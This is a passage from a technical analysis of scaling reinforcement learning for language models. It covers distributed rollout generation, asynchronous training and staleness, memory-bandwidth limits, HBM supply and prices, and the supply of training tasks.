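Throughput was 1.3 to 9.5 times as high with patches as with full copies, and came within 9% of an ideal single data centre. Ruan and colleagues estimated that ideal from their own timings, substituting the transfer times of a fast local network. They also got 21% to 59% more tokens per dollar than from reserved clusters with fast networks, because they could rent scattered GPUs by the hour.

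The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and each generator was a single GPU. Ruan and colleagues expect larger mixtures of experts to benefit even more but lacked the GPUs to test one. However, rounding differences can cause a problem in larger models that small ones mostly avoid. Dzhulgakov explained that chips round slightly differently when they add numbers in a different order, and that in a mixture of experts a difference in the fifth decimal place can send a token to another expert. Mixing chip types probably makes such mismatches more common. Recording which experts the generator used, as Cursor does, is one remedy, but it adds the extra traffic described earlier.

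### What still favours one site

All of these systems keep the trainer in one place, and even Fireworks AI, whose business is remote generation, accepts that this is necessary. Miahi and Belilovsky tried splitting the work among several trainers, which run separately for a few updates and then exchange only the changes large enough to alter a 16-bit weight. On small models and mathematics problems, this worked as well as exchanging everything and cut the traffic more than 17-fold. It still needed about 2.6 gigabits per second for a 7-billion-parameter model, 13 times as much as sending patches to generators, and nobody has shown that it works at the scale of Composer 2.

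Very large models also limit how small each generation site can be. Each site needs enough memory for the whole model and its KV caches. A terabyte of weights alone would fill 42 RTX 3090s, which would have to exchange data for every token they generated. Jiang therefore uses a "serving island", a group of chips that can run the whole model, as the unit to distribute. In practice, this means a rack or several servers in a data centre, which rules out most volunteers.

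Security is probably the strongest objection for a frontier developer, because every site that generates rollouts holds a complete and nearly up-to-date copy of the model. Prime Intellect could accept this because it planned to publish INTELLECT-2 anyway. A company whose weights are its main asset would be leaking them if it gave volunteers copies. The checks in INTELLECT-2 would not help, because they verify that a volunteer ran the right model but can't detect whether the volunteer kept it. Patches need protection too, since anyone with one full copy and all later patches can rebuild every new version.

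Generating rollouts in a company's own data centres or a trusted cloud is much less risky, because developers already put their released models in many places to serve users. It still adds some risk, because a model in training may be more capable than any released model, and each extra site has staff, networks and storage to secure. A developer could reasonably accept that risk for five well-guarded sites but refuse it for five hundred rented ones.

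A failed generator loses only its unfinished rollouts, while one failed server can stop a trainer, so reliability is a weaker reason to keep both at one site than it might seem. Long-distance links do fail, and Ruan and colleagues note that the cheapest rented machines typically last only a few hours before the cloud company takes them back. But Cursor's run continued through several partial or complete outages of its generation and environment services. Tolerating these failures requires more complicated software, which has to track versions, recover lost work and bring returning machines up to date.

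### Power at one site and power in total

The benefit of generating rollouts elsewhere depends on what share of the chips generate them. Suppose an RL run needs 400 megawatts and uses three generating chips for every training chip, close to the ratio in INTELLECT-3. A developer that moves all the generating chips elsewhere needs only 100 megawatts at the training site.

Cassano thinks ratios like this are unnecessary. He told Sequoia Capital that it is a "myth" that RL needs far more compute for generation than for training, and blamed poorly optimised open-source software. In theory, he said, generation should need only a third as many chips as training. That is the 2N-to-6N ratio, and it doesn't allow for slow decoding or discarded rollouts. At that ratio, the training site would still need 300 of the 400 megawatts. As generation software improves, moving generation elsewhere frees less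 power at the main site.

Dispersing rollout generation lets RL use chips it otherwise could not, such as small clusters, older GPUs and spare capacity in distant regions. It still requires the full 400 megawatts of chips and the electricity to run them. If the dispersed arrangement runs 9% slower, as it did in Ruan and colleagues' tests, the same output takes about 10% more chip time.

Generating rollouts far from the training cluster also doesn't shrink the largest site a developer wants, as long as pretraining keeps growing. A company with a gigawatt campus for pretraining could fit the whole 400-megawatt RL run there. Distant generators would mainly help such a company by letting most of the campus start pretraining the next model while RL on the current one continues elsewhere.

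## Long tasks and the time a training run takes

More chips let a developer run more rollouts at once, but they do little to make any one rollout finish sooner. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one set of chips can't generate the second half of a rollout while another set generates the first. At 100 tokens per second, a rollout of a million tokens takes about 2.8 hours, plus any time the model spends waiting for a test suite or a web page. Spreading the model over more chips makes each rollout somewhat faster but reduces the chips' total output.

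Large training runs often last up to 90 days, according to an Epoch AI researcher's comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. If every update waits for all of its rollouts, a 90-day run has time for about 4,300 updates on half-hour tasks but only 270 on eight-hour tasks. For comparison, the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, on short mathematics problems, made 7,400 updates.

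### Waiting for the slowest rollout

*Heddle* (2026) reports that in RL on a coding task, the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. *Pacemaker* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which seven rollouts in a group of eight finished within 148 seconds and the eighth took 470. Under GRPO, training could not use the seven finished rollouts until the eighth was done.

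Larger groups make such delays more likely. If each rollout has a 95% chance of finishing within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all of them finish in that time is 66% for a group of eight (0.95⁸) and 44% for a group of 16.

*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for tasks that last hours. The Alibaba team trained models to build whole software repositories from written specifications. With a 122-billion-parameter model, the average rollout took 1.93 hours, but the slowest in each group of 16 took 2.96 hours on average.

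### Ways to avoid the wait

Developers have four main ways to keep chips busy while long rollouts finish.

1. **Overlap generation with training.** Generators start on the next batch while the trainer works on the last one, as in all asynchronous RL.
2. **Replace the weights in mid-rollout.** As in Beam's run, generators continue an unfinished rollout with the new weights. In Fu, Gao and colleagues' *AReaL* (2025), they also discard the KV cache and recompute it, and the ability to interrupt rollouts raised generation speed by 12% to 17% in two tests. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, keep the old cache to save time and found that this made little difference to the model's output.
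3. **Pause long attempts and resume them later.** The system in *APRIL* (2025) starts more rollouts than it needs, stops when enough have finished and continues the rest in later rounds. This raised rollout throughput by up to 44%.
4. **Drop the slowest.** The trainer goes ahead without rollouts that miss a deadline, as in Beam's run.

The last two work less well for long tasks with tools. Pausing a coding attempt may require saving the state of its files and running programs as well as its text. Wang and colleagues train with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and have no general way to save and resume a live session. If the model stops responding, the session may stall or time out.

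Dropping slow rollouts wastes hours of work and can also skew what the model learns, because harder tasks tend to take longer. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem at the start of asynchronous training, when the short rollouts arrive first. To counter this, the training system generates several batches before the first update, so that long rollouts have time to finish. Later in the run, it keeps long rollouts but ignores tokens that are too stale.

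Wang and colleagues instead score whatever the model has built when time runs out. About 6% of rollouts in the 122-billion-parameter run reached the task's time limit, and most of these could still contribute to training.

None of these methods speeds up a rollout. They let the trainer make several updates while it runs:

updates in a run ≈ run length × staleness limit / rollout time

If rollouts are allowed to be up to eight updates old, the trainer can update once an hour on eight-hour tasks, which gives roughly 2,160 updates in 90 days instead of 270.

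| Rollout time | Updates in 90 days, waiting for every rollout | Updates in 90 days, rollouts up to eight updates old |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 780 | 6,200 |
| 8 hours | 270 | 2,160 |
| 1 day | 90 | 720 |
| 1 week | 13 | 100 |

The extra updates require more chips. To supply a full batch every hour, the generators need about eight batches in progress at once. Qu and colleagues found that adding a second batch in progress shortened the rollout stage from 591 to 501 seconds. Adding a third and fourth didn't shorten it further, partly because the additional rollouts competed for cache memory.

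### Why staleness can harm learning

RL raises or lowers the probability of a rollout's tokens according to how well the rollout scored. If an older version wrote the rollout, the trainer is correcting choices that the current model might no longer make, while missing mistakes it has since started to make. The usual correction gives each token a weight:

weight = probability under the current model / probability under the version that wrote it

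A token whose probability has risen from 20% to 40% gets a weight of 2. Very large weights let a few rollouts dominate an update, so Piché et al. and Wang et al. both cap them at 5. Even with a cap, uneven weights waste data. Four rollouts with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 carry about as much information as 2.3 equally weighted ones (8²/28).

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL method, also limits how far an update can move the model from a reference version. The reference is normally the version that generated the rollout, so stale rollouts keep the model close to older, weaker weights. Fu and colleagues use a recent version as the reference instead. They tested both choices of reference on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 42.0 on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest when trained only on fresh rollouts.

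| Maximum staleness, in updates | AIME score, standard PPO | AIME score, recent reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Staleness of up to eight updates did little harm with the recent reference. Each score comes from a single run, and standard PPO did worse at a limit of four than at eight, so small differences in the table mean little. Khatri and colleagues also found that a limit of eight worked best for their 8-billion-parameter model.

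When weights change mid-rollout, a limit on the age of the oldest token can exaggerate how stale the data is, because later tokens come from newer versions of the model. In Piché and colleagues' run, some tokens were more than 50,000 rollouts old, or about 50 updates. By the measure of wasted data above, the batches were still about as useful as those from a conventional system that made eight updates per round of generation.

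Stale rollouts can also look worse than they are. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of fresh rollouts passed, compared with 55.6% of rollouts that were one update old. Harder problems take longer, so their rollouts are more often stale, and the gap vanished when the comparison covered problems of equal difficulty. The stale rollouts were therefore not of lower quality, but the comparison doesn't directly measure how much the model learned from them.

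However, more updates may not bring proportionally more learning. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how many updates the trainer made before it sent new weights to the generators. The highest stable learning rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, so for a run already near its stability limit, eight times the staleness would mean steps about an eighth as large, and 2,160 stale updates might move the model no further than 270 fresh ones. They used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and left out corrections for staleness, so a well-corrected run should do better. They also found that lowering the learning rate sometimes only postponed a collapse, so weeks of rising scores don't prove that a long run is stable.

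### Speed-ups on short and long tasks

On mathematics and coding problems with a single answer, asynchronous training was typically about twice as fast as waiting.

| Source | Model size | Chips | Tasks | Speed-up over waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 128 H800s | Mathematics | 2.8× |
| Fu and colleagues | 7 billion | 192 H800s | Mathematics | 2.3× |
| Fu and colleagues | 14 billion | 256 H800s | Coding | 2.2× |
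| Fu and colleagues | 32 billion | 384 H800s | Coding | 1.6× |
| Piché and colleagues | 7 billion | 128 H100s | Mathematics | about 2× |

Fu and colleagues allowed training on outputs from model versions up to eight updates old for mathematics and up to four for coding. Piché and colleagues partly estimated the speed of their conventional system instead of timing it on all 128 chips.

Prime Intellect's software, prime-rl, supports only asynchronous training. Senghaas and colleagues call this the only practical way to scale RL to long tasks with tools, and used it for INTELLECT-3. The paper *PRIME-RL* reports up to 30,000 tokens per second for a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 24 H200 GPUs, but does not compare this with a synchronous system.

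The simplest asynchronous design lost its advantage on tasks lasting hours. Wang and colleagues compared three systems on Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, each with the same number of chips and the same staleness limits. More than 60% of the groups took at least four hours.

- A fixed split, with some chips always generating and the others always training, took 134.6 hours for 48 updates.
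- A shared pool, in which all the chips generated and then all trained, took 91.5 hours.
- Wang and colleagues' own system, QwenGyre, took 75.4 hours. It moves small groups of chips into training as rollouts finish, while the other chips keep serving the unfinished ones.

The fixed split did worst because its training chips sat idle while rollouts ran for hours. But it was about 30% faster than the shared pool on terminal tasks with the 122-billion-parameter model. A looser staleness limit might have helped it on the long tasks too. Wang and colleagues held average staleness to 1 or 1.5 updates in the smaller model's tests, while Fu and colleagues allowed up to eight.

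Qu and colleagues at Ant Group report a further gain from finishing nearly complete groups first. If each group needs eight rollouts, 56 finished rollouts can make seven complete groups or eight groups that are each missing one. On software tasks with a 124-billion-parameter model and 64 H200s, their system was 1.3 to 1.84 times as fast as three others, including QwenGyre and AReaL.

The reasons for avoiding idle chips therefore also apply to long tasks, but training on them may not speed up twofold or tolerate rollouts that are eight updates old. Beam's run is some evidence that training can tolerate old rollouts, since its tokens were several versions old on average, but most of its rollouts took only minutes. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies a different training method that may tolerate delay better, but it tested one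 model in one environment with simulated delays. None of these studies measures how well a large model learns from eight-hour rollouts that are eight updates old.

### Whether time could run out before chips

When tasks take a few hours, elapsed time slows training but does not yet set a hard limit. At QwenGyre's pace, a 90-day run could fit about 1,370 updates. Far fewer can be useful, since the first 48 updates raised Qwen 3.8's score on a repository-building test from 52.5% to 58.5%.

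Week-long tasks would be much harder to train on, because a training run would have time for only about 100 updates, even at a staleness limit of eight. Piché and colleagues expect that, with enough chips, learning speed will depend on how fast a model generates and how fast its environment responds. A developer could still use extra chips for more rollouts per update, but Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the benefit of more attempts per problem levels off.

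According to Globaia, which republishes METR's data, by April 2026 AI agents could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person roughly 17 hours, and this task length was doubling every 129 days. If rollout times grew at the same rate, half-hour rollouts would become eight-hour ones in about 17 months. But METR measures human working time, and agents often work faster than people. Faster chips and more concise models would also shorten rollouts.

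A developer could train for longer. Training runs have lengthened by about 30% a year over the past ten years, and the Epoch AI researcher notes that they would reach nine months by the end of the decade if this trend continued. A nine-month run would triple the number of updates, but a rival that started later could use better chips and methods.

Long tasks also slow the experiments that come before the main run. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that experiments are much harder when a model takes three hours to respond. Developers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need the result of one to design the next. Brown calls this "the strongest case for long timelines", meaning the view that very capable AI is still far off.

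Time would matter much less if skills learned on short tasks transferred to long ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in agents that do long research tasks. During training, they split each rollout into short chunks and carried over only the question, the initial plan and the last few reasoning steps. After training, the model ran with its full context. It nearly matched a model trained on full rollouts of 128,000 tokens, and training was about twice as fast.

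This is good evidence that a model can train with short contexts and then use long ones, but weaker evidence that practice on one-hour jobs prepares it for week-long projects, because the chunks were still parts of one long task. Transfer seems most likely for skills the model uses throughout a project, such as fixing a failed test. To learn to avoid an early design mistake that causes trouble only days later, the model may need rollouts long enough for the trouble to appear, or a grader that can spot the mistake right away.

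## Memory bandwidth and the supply of high-bandwidth memory

How fast a model generates a rollout depends largely on how fast its chips can read memory. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips are formulas in B, the number of simultaneous requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The table shows the time for the whole batch in milliseconds, at the rack's rated speeds of 576 terabytes per second for memory and 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for 4-bit arithmetic.

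| Phase | Moving data | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.9 + 0.0005B | 1B |
| Decode | 868 + 0.5B | 0.3B |

The 868 milliseconds are spent reading the weights, which all the requests share, and the 0.5B is spent reading each request's KV cache. Each token adds about 35 kilobytes to a cache, so a request with an average of 8,500 tokens in context has a cache of about 300 megabytes. Arithmetic time also grows with B. Of the 0.3 milliseconds per request in decode, multiplying by the weights takes about 0.1 and attention takes about 0.2.

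Decode therefore needs 868/B + 0.5 milliseconds of data movement per request, where B is the number of requests in the batch. This is about 9 milliseconds with 100 requests and 1.4 with 1,000. With only a few requests, the formula overestimates data movement, because the chips can skip experts that no token uses. Each token uses 8 of 384 experts in each layer, so 100 requests use about 88% of the experts if selection is even and independent. With more requests than that, skipping unused experts saves little.

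### When arithmetic becomes the limit

In this example, decode alone never becomes compute-bound, because the data movement term, 0.5B, is always larger than the arithmetic term, 0.3B. But serving systems can use the idle processor to start processing the next batch's inputs, a technique called chunked prefill. If the two kinds of work overlap perfectly, the batch takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds for data movement or 1.3B milliseconds for arithmetic, whichever is longer.

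These are equal at about 1,090 requests. Epoch AI puts the crossover near 870 because its formula for this step uses 0.5B for decode arithmetic instead of the 0.3B given in its text. By either estimate, a batch of several hundred requests is memory-bound. Past the crossover, adding requests makes each one slower without producing more tokens in total.

### A reasoning rollout

A rollout on a mathematics problem typically has a short prompt and a very long answer. With 1,000 input tokens and 32,000 output tokens, the average context during decode is 17,000 tokens (1,000 + 32,000/2), twice as long as in the first example. Reading the caches and computing attention therefore take twice as long per output token. Over the whole rollout, in milliseconds:

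data movement = 27,800 + 32B

arithmetic = 16B

Prefill adds only about 0.1B to the arithmetic, so there is almost nothing for chunked prefill to fill the idle time with.

| Rollouts at once | Time to finish | Tokens per second, whole rack | Processor busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 seconds | 103,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 60 seconds | 535,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 348 seconds | 920,000 | 46% |

However many rollouts the rack runs, moving data takes at least twice as long as the arithmetic, so doubling the processor's arithmetic speed would not finish any of these batches sooner. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rollouts increases output only 1.7-fold, because by then the chips spend most of their time reading caches rather than weights.

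### Agentic requests with long inputs

Coding agents usually have the opposite pattern, with long inputs and short outputs. Epoch AI finds that the crossover falls to 130 requests for 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. That implies about 8 milliseconds of arithmetic per request, over five times as much as with 8,000 input tokens, while reading the cache takes only three times as long. The arithmetic grows faster because attention's share of it during prefill increases with the square of the input length.

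| Input and output tokens | Data movement (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Becomes compute-bound at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 869 + 0.5B | 1.3B | 870 to 1,090 requests |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 869 + 1.5B | about 8B | 130 requests |
| 1,000 and 32,000 | 27,800 + 32B | 16B | never |

Epoch AI describes long-context work such as software engineering as "more deeply memory-bound". This is consistent with the falling crossover when prefill and decode are considered separately. Most of the 8 milliseconds is prefill. Decode becomes more memory-bound as the context grows, with data movement for the cache taking about 1.7 times as long as the arithmetic at 8,500 tokens and about 2.4 times as long at 128,500.

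The overlap also works less well at long context. Chunked prefill can combine prefill and decode only in the steps that use the weights. Attention runs separately because each request has its own cache. The chips therefore do the arithmetic-heavy attention for prefill and then read the caches for decode, alternating between the limits of arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

Finally, Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, although an agent has processed most of its 25,000 input tokens in earlier turns. Chips that have kept the cache from those turns need to prefill only the new tokens. In a separate price calculation, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of input tokens come from the cache. On that assumption, the crossover would rise from 130 back to at least several hundred requests.

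A coding agent is therefore likely to be compute-bound when it first reads a repository and memory-bound in later turns. RL makes the work more compute-bound if the generators recompute their caches after a weight update, as Beam's did.

### What real systems achieve

To correct for the gap between rated and real speeds, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmarks of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. In the best fit, processors reached 65% of their rated speed and memory reached 30%, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. For the 8,000-token requests, the correction lowered a rack's estimated output from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

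Rollouts slow down much more. The 32,000-token rollout takes about six minutes in a batch of 1,000, up from one minute, and 22 minutes in a batch of 10,000. The rack produces 2.7 times as many tokens per second with the larger batch, so a developer can get more rollouts from the same chips by accepting slower ones. However, slower rollouts are also staler when they reach the trainer.

The calibration also makes more work memory-bound, because memory falls further short of its rating than the processors do. For 8,000-token inputs, the crossover rises to between 4,500 and 8,700 requests, depending on the figure used for decode arithmetic.

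However, the 30% also includes time that the chips spend sending data to one another, because Epoch AI doesn't model that communication separately. Faster HBM would not recover that time. The fixed delay matters even more in small batches, accounting for 160 of the 263 seconds with 100 rollouts at once. The fit is also less certain for a full rack, because the largest systems tested were substantially smaller.

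Nvidia's next version of the rack, which uses GB300 chips, has 50% more processing speed and 54% more memory, but the same memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second. The extra memory lets it hold the caches of more rollouts at once, but it can't read them any faster.

### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. Manufacturers build memory cells on a silicon wafer in much the same way for HBM as for ordinary DRAM. For HBM, they also add metal-filled vertical channels, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), through each chip, or die. Tiny metal bumps connect each die to the next, and a base die at the bottom of the stack passes data to and from the processor.

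A manufacturer can convert a DRAM line to HBM because the early steps in making them are similar. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, the main additions are tools for forming the TSVs and more capacity for making bumps, which HBM wafers need on both sides. HBM and ordinary memory therefore compete for the same wafers.

HBM consumes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM because it is harder to make, according to figures from a Seoul event held by the market research firm TrendForce, reported by 장 (2026) in *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'* for ZDNet Korea. The same figures show HBM's share of the three largest manufacturers' DRAM wafers rising from 23% in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027.

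That moves about seven of every 100 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. At a ratio of 3.5 to 1, those seven wafers hold as many bits of HBM as two wafers of ordinary memory. The shift alone would increase HBM output by about 30%. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts growth of 50–60% in HBM bit shipments, so the rest has to come from more wafers, denser dies and fewer defects. TrendForce expects supply to fall short of demand even with this growth.

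The shortage of ordinary memory affects AI developers too. Cloud companies and server makers reduced the memory in their servers in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia halved the ordinary memory on its next processor modules, according to TrendForce. RL environments mostly run on such servers, so producing more HBM for the generators can make the environments more expensive to run.

### Prices and the length of the shortage

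In September 2026, TrendForce forecast that the average price of HBM would rise 121% in 2027 (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, on the Korean site iNews24). By November, it forecast a 122% rise, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). At those average prices, the 13.4 terabytes of HBM in a GB200 rack would cost about $180,000 in 2026 and $400,000 in 2027.

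Some of the increase comes from a shift toward HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, which costs more than older types. Sean reports that its share of shipments will go from 31% to 51%. At 2026 prices, that shift would raise the average by only about 7%, so nearly all of the increase is a higher price for the same product. Part of the increase is also a delayed reaction to the steep rise in ordinary DRAM prices. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains that manufacturers' annual contracts kept HBM prices from following that rise.

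TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grows 50%. Spending on everything else would then have to fall by about 9% in 2027. This is hard to believe, because TrendForce also forecasts, in Sean's report, that AI chip shipments will grow 54% in the same year.

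Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. SK Hynix, a South Korean company that supplies HBM to Nvidia, says it could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this, because buyers who expect years of shortage will sign long contracts at high prices. It already has such contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, and its operating margin was about 80% in the third quarter of 2026. Investors seem less sure that this will continue, since its shares had fallen by more than half from their mid-year peak.

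Omdia, a research firm that does not sell memory, gives a fairly similar date. It expects HBM prices to start falling in 2030, after new factories open in 2028 and 2029 (황, 2026, *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수*). TrendForce is more cautious about 2028. 장 lists planned additions of 400,000 wafers a month at Samsung and 300,000 at SK Hynix, and mentions that US politics could delay data centres. If the capacity were added and data centres were delayed, the shortage could end well before 2030. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of eventual overcapacity.

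The shortage looks fairly certain to last through 2027, because the factories that could end it won't be producing in volume by then. The claim about 2030 is much weaker, because it depends on AI spending as well as factory construction.

### Shorter stacks

Chip designers have started to respond by planning for less memory per chip. Nvidia had designed Rubin Ultra, an upcoming GPU, around stacks of 12 DRAM dies. According to TrendForce, it has also been considering stacks of eight since the third quarter of 2026.

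With 24 dies, a manufacturer can make two 12-layer stacks or three 8-layer ones. The total memory is the same, but the shorter stacks can supply 50% more GPUs. Each shorter stack also keeps its full bandwidth, which depends on the number and speed of its data lines, not on the number of dies. But every stack needs its own base die, so 8-layer stacks cost 10–20% more per unit of capacity, as 박 reports.

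This is a good trade for rollouts. If the GB200 rack lost a third of its memory, it could hold about 7,300 of the 32,000-token rollouts instead of 11,100. Its output would fall by only about 4% at rated speeds, or 8% after Epoch AI's corrections, because bandwidth was already the limit. Serving users would lose even less, since a rack that filled its memory would generate too slowly for them. Reading all 13.4 terabytes takes 23 milliseconds at the rated speed and 78 at 30% of it, which limits each user to fewer than 13 tokens per second. Epoch AI assumes users accept no fewer than 35 tokens per second.

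Accounts of Nvidia's motive differ. Contacts of the investment bank Cantor said Nvidia wanted to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs despite the HBM shortage, according to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. TrendForce thinks Nvidia puts the speed of each data line first and the number of GPUs second. Both attribute the change to scarce supply, not weak demand.

### Ways to need less memory traffic

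Kimi already uses two methods to reduce the data it moves. One is multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache by storing a short summary vector for each token in place of the full set of keys and values. Attention then takes roughly three times as much arithmetic during decode, according to Epoch AI, but this is worthwhile when the processor is mostly idle. If Kimi's cache were ten times as large, a batch of 1,000 rollouts would take 348 seconds at rated speeds instead of 60.

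Lower precision also reduces the time spent reading from memory. Each pass over Kimi's weights would take four times as long at 16 bits per weight as it does at 4. Storing the cache at 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the time needed to read it, so in very large batches of rollouts, data movement would take barely longer than arithmetic. But RL is more sensitive to rounding than ordinary serving, because the trainer relies on the probabilities that the generator recorded.

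Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one pass over memory. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, much as it processes an input, and keeps those that match its own output. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decode output at a fixed batch size. For requests with 8,000 input tokens, the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times, since prefill doesn't benefit.

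Rollouts with short prompts should gain more, but only until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With three tokens per pass, the data movement time for the 32,000-token rollout falls to about 9,300 + 10.7B milliseconds, while the arithmetic still takes at least 16B milliseconds. Generation then becomes compute-bound at about 1,700 rollouts, whereas without speculative decoding it never did. The extra arithmetic for rejected guesses would lower that threshold. In RL, the draft model also has to keep up with a main model that changes every few minutes.

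A more radical option is to use different chips for prefill and decode. For 100 requests with 8,000-token inputs, prefill needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic but less than 1 millisecond of data movement. A chip built only for prefill could therefore manage with about a hundredth of the memory bandwidth, which cheaper memory could supply, leaving the HBM for decode. The system would have to send each finished cache to the decode chips, but sending 280 megabytes over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes only 22 milliseconds. The saving depends on the workload, since agents that read long files would keep the prefill chips busy, while mathematics rollouts would hardly use them.

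Other chips, such as Groq's, avoid HBM by keeping weights in memory on the processor itself, which is far faster but takes up much more silicon per byte. With half a gigabyte of this memory per chip, a system would need 1,000 chips to hold Kimi's weights, before storing any caches. Analyst Son In-joon expects volumes of Groq's chips and other inference chips to grow, according to *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026). This design suits users who will pay for very fast answers, but it is less suited to large batches of long rollouts because their caches take up more space than the weights. The caches for 1,000 finished rollouts of 33,000 tokens need 1.2 terabytes.

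Better HBM will arrive more slowly. *2040년 HBM 36단·낸드 2000단"…메모리 기술 경쟁 가속* (권, 2026) reports on a Korean industry roadmap in which the bandwidth of a stack rises from 3–3.6 terabytes a second in 2026 to 8 in 2031, or about 20% a year. Taller stacks also trap heat and can warp, and manufacturers want to replace the bumps between dies with direct copper joints to keep the stacks thin. The roadmap also includes high-bandwidth flash, which uses the type of memory found in storage drives. It could hold weights cheaply, but flash is slow to write, a disadvantage for caches and for weights that change with every RL update.

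### Memory, packaging or processors

When a chip generates long rollouts, memory bandwidth limits its speed well before processing power does. There is less conclusive evidence that memory also limits how many chips the industry can make.

An AI chip needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two, all of which are scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, calls its version CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. They could in principle outbid phone makers for more dies, but there was almost no HBM left to buy.

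The HBM limit is less rigid than that contrast suggests. HBM took only 23% of DRAM wafers in 2026, so AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for memory too, and they are doing so. TrendForce expects smartphone shipments to fall 7.8% in 2027 and laptop shipments 10.6%, according to Sean. But AI companies can't quickly buy the equipment to turn those wafers into stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, which suggests that they see memory as the constraint most worth removing.

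Packaging was the main bottleneck earlier, but it is easing. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that TSMC's shortfall in CoWoS packaging was on course to narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026, and concludes that HBM had become the binding constraint. Sean compares TrendForce's forecasts for 2027, in which Samsung and SK Hynix will be able to process 42% more wafers for stacking by the end of the year, while packaging capacity will grow 83%.

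Those growth rates don't settle whether memory or packaging is the tighter limit, partly because they leave out Micron, the third large manufacturer, and don't account for the shorter stacks. If the average stack went from 12 layers to 10, the same 42% more wafers would make 70% more stacks. If every stack went to eight layers, they would make 113% more, and packaging would become the tighter limit. HBM4's larger dies have the opposite effect, since fewer of them fit on a wafer.

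SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by contrast, ranks the 3-nanometre wafers from which TSMC makes the newest processor dies among the largest constraints, alongside memory. That ranking is compatible with Epoch AI's 12% if TSMC's other customers hold long contracts or if AI demand has grown a lot since 2025. It also implies that a sudden increase in HBM supply might not yield many more finished chips.

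HBM is probably the tightest of the three through 2027, but not by much. A shortage of finished chips slows pretraining as well as generation, because both need the same GPUs. Weak memory on each chip slows generation more than pretraining, but the long-term trend in memory is better than the current shortage might imply. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has been growing 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for processing speed, so the imbalance in decode has been shrinking. With HBM shipments growing only 50–60% in 2027, sustaining 4.1-fold growth in bandwidth would require each new gigabyte to deliver about 2.6 times as much bandwidth as the year before. Faster data lines and shorter stacks could provide some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

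## The supply of environments and tasks to train on

Extra rollout capacity is little use to a developer that has run out of suitable tasks. Pretraining could draw on the whole public internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch, as Kourabi and Patel point out.

### What makes a task useful

Under GRPO, only groups with mixed scores teach the model anything. If each of eight rollouts succeeds with probability p, the share of groups that contain both successes and failures is:

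share of useful groups = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

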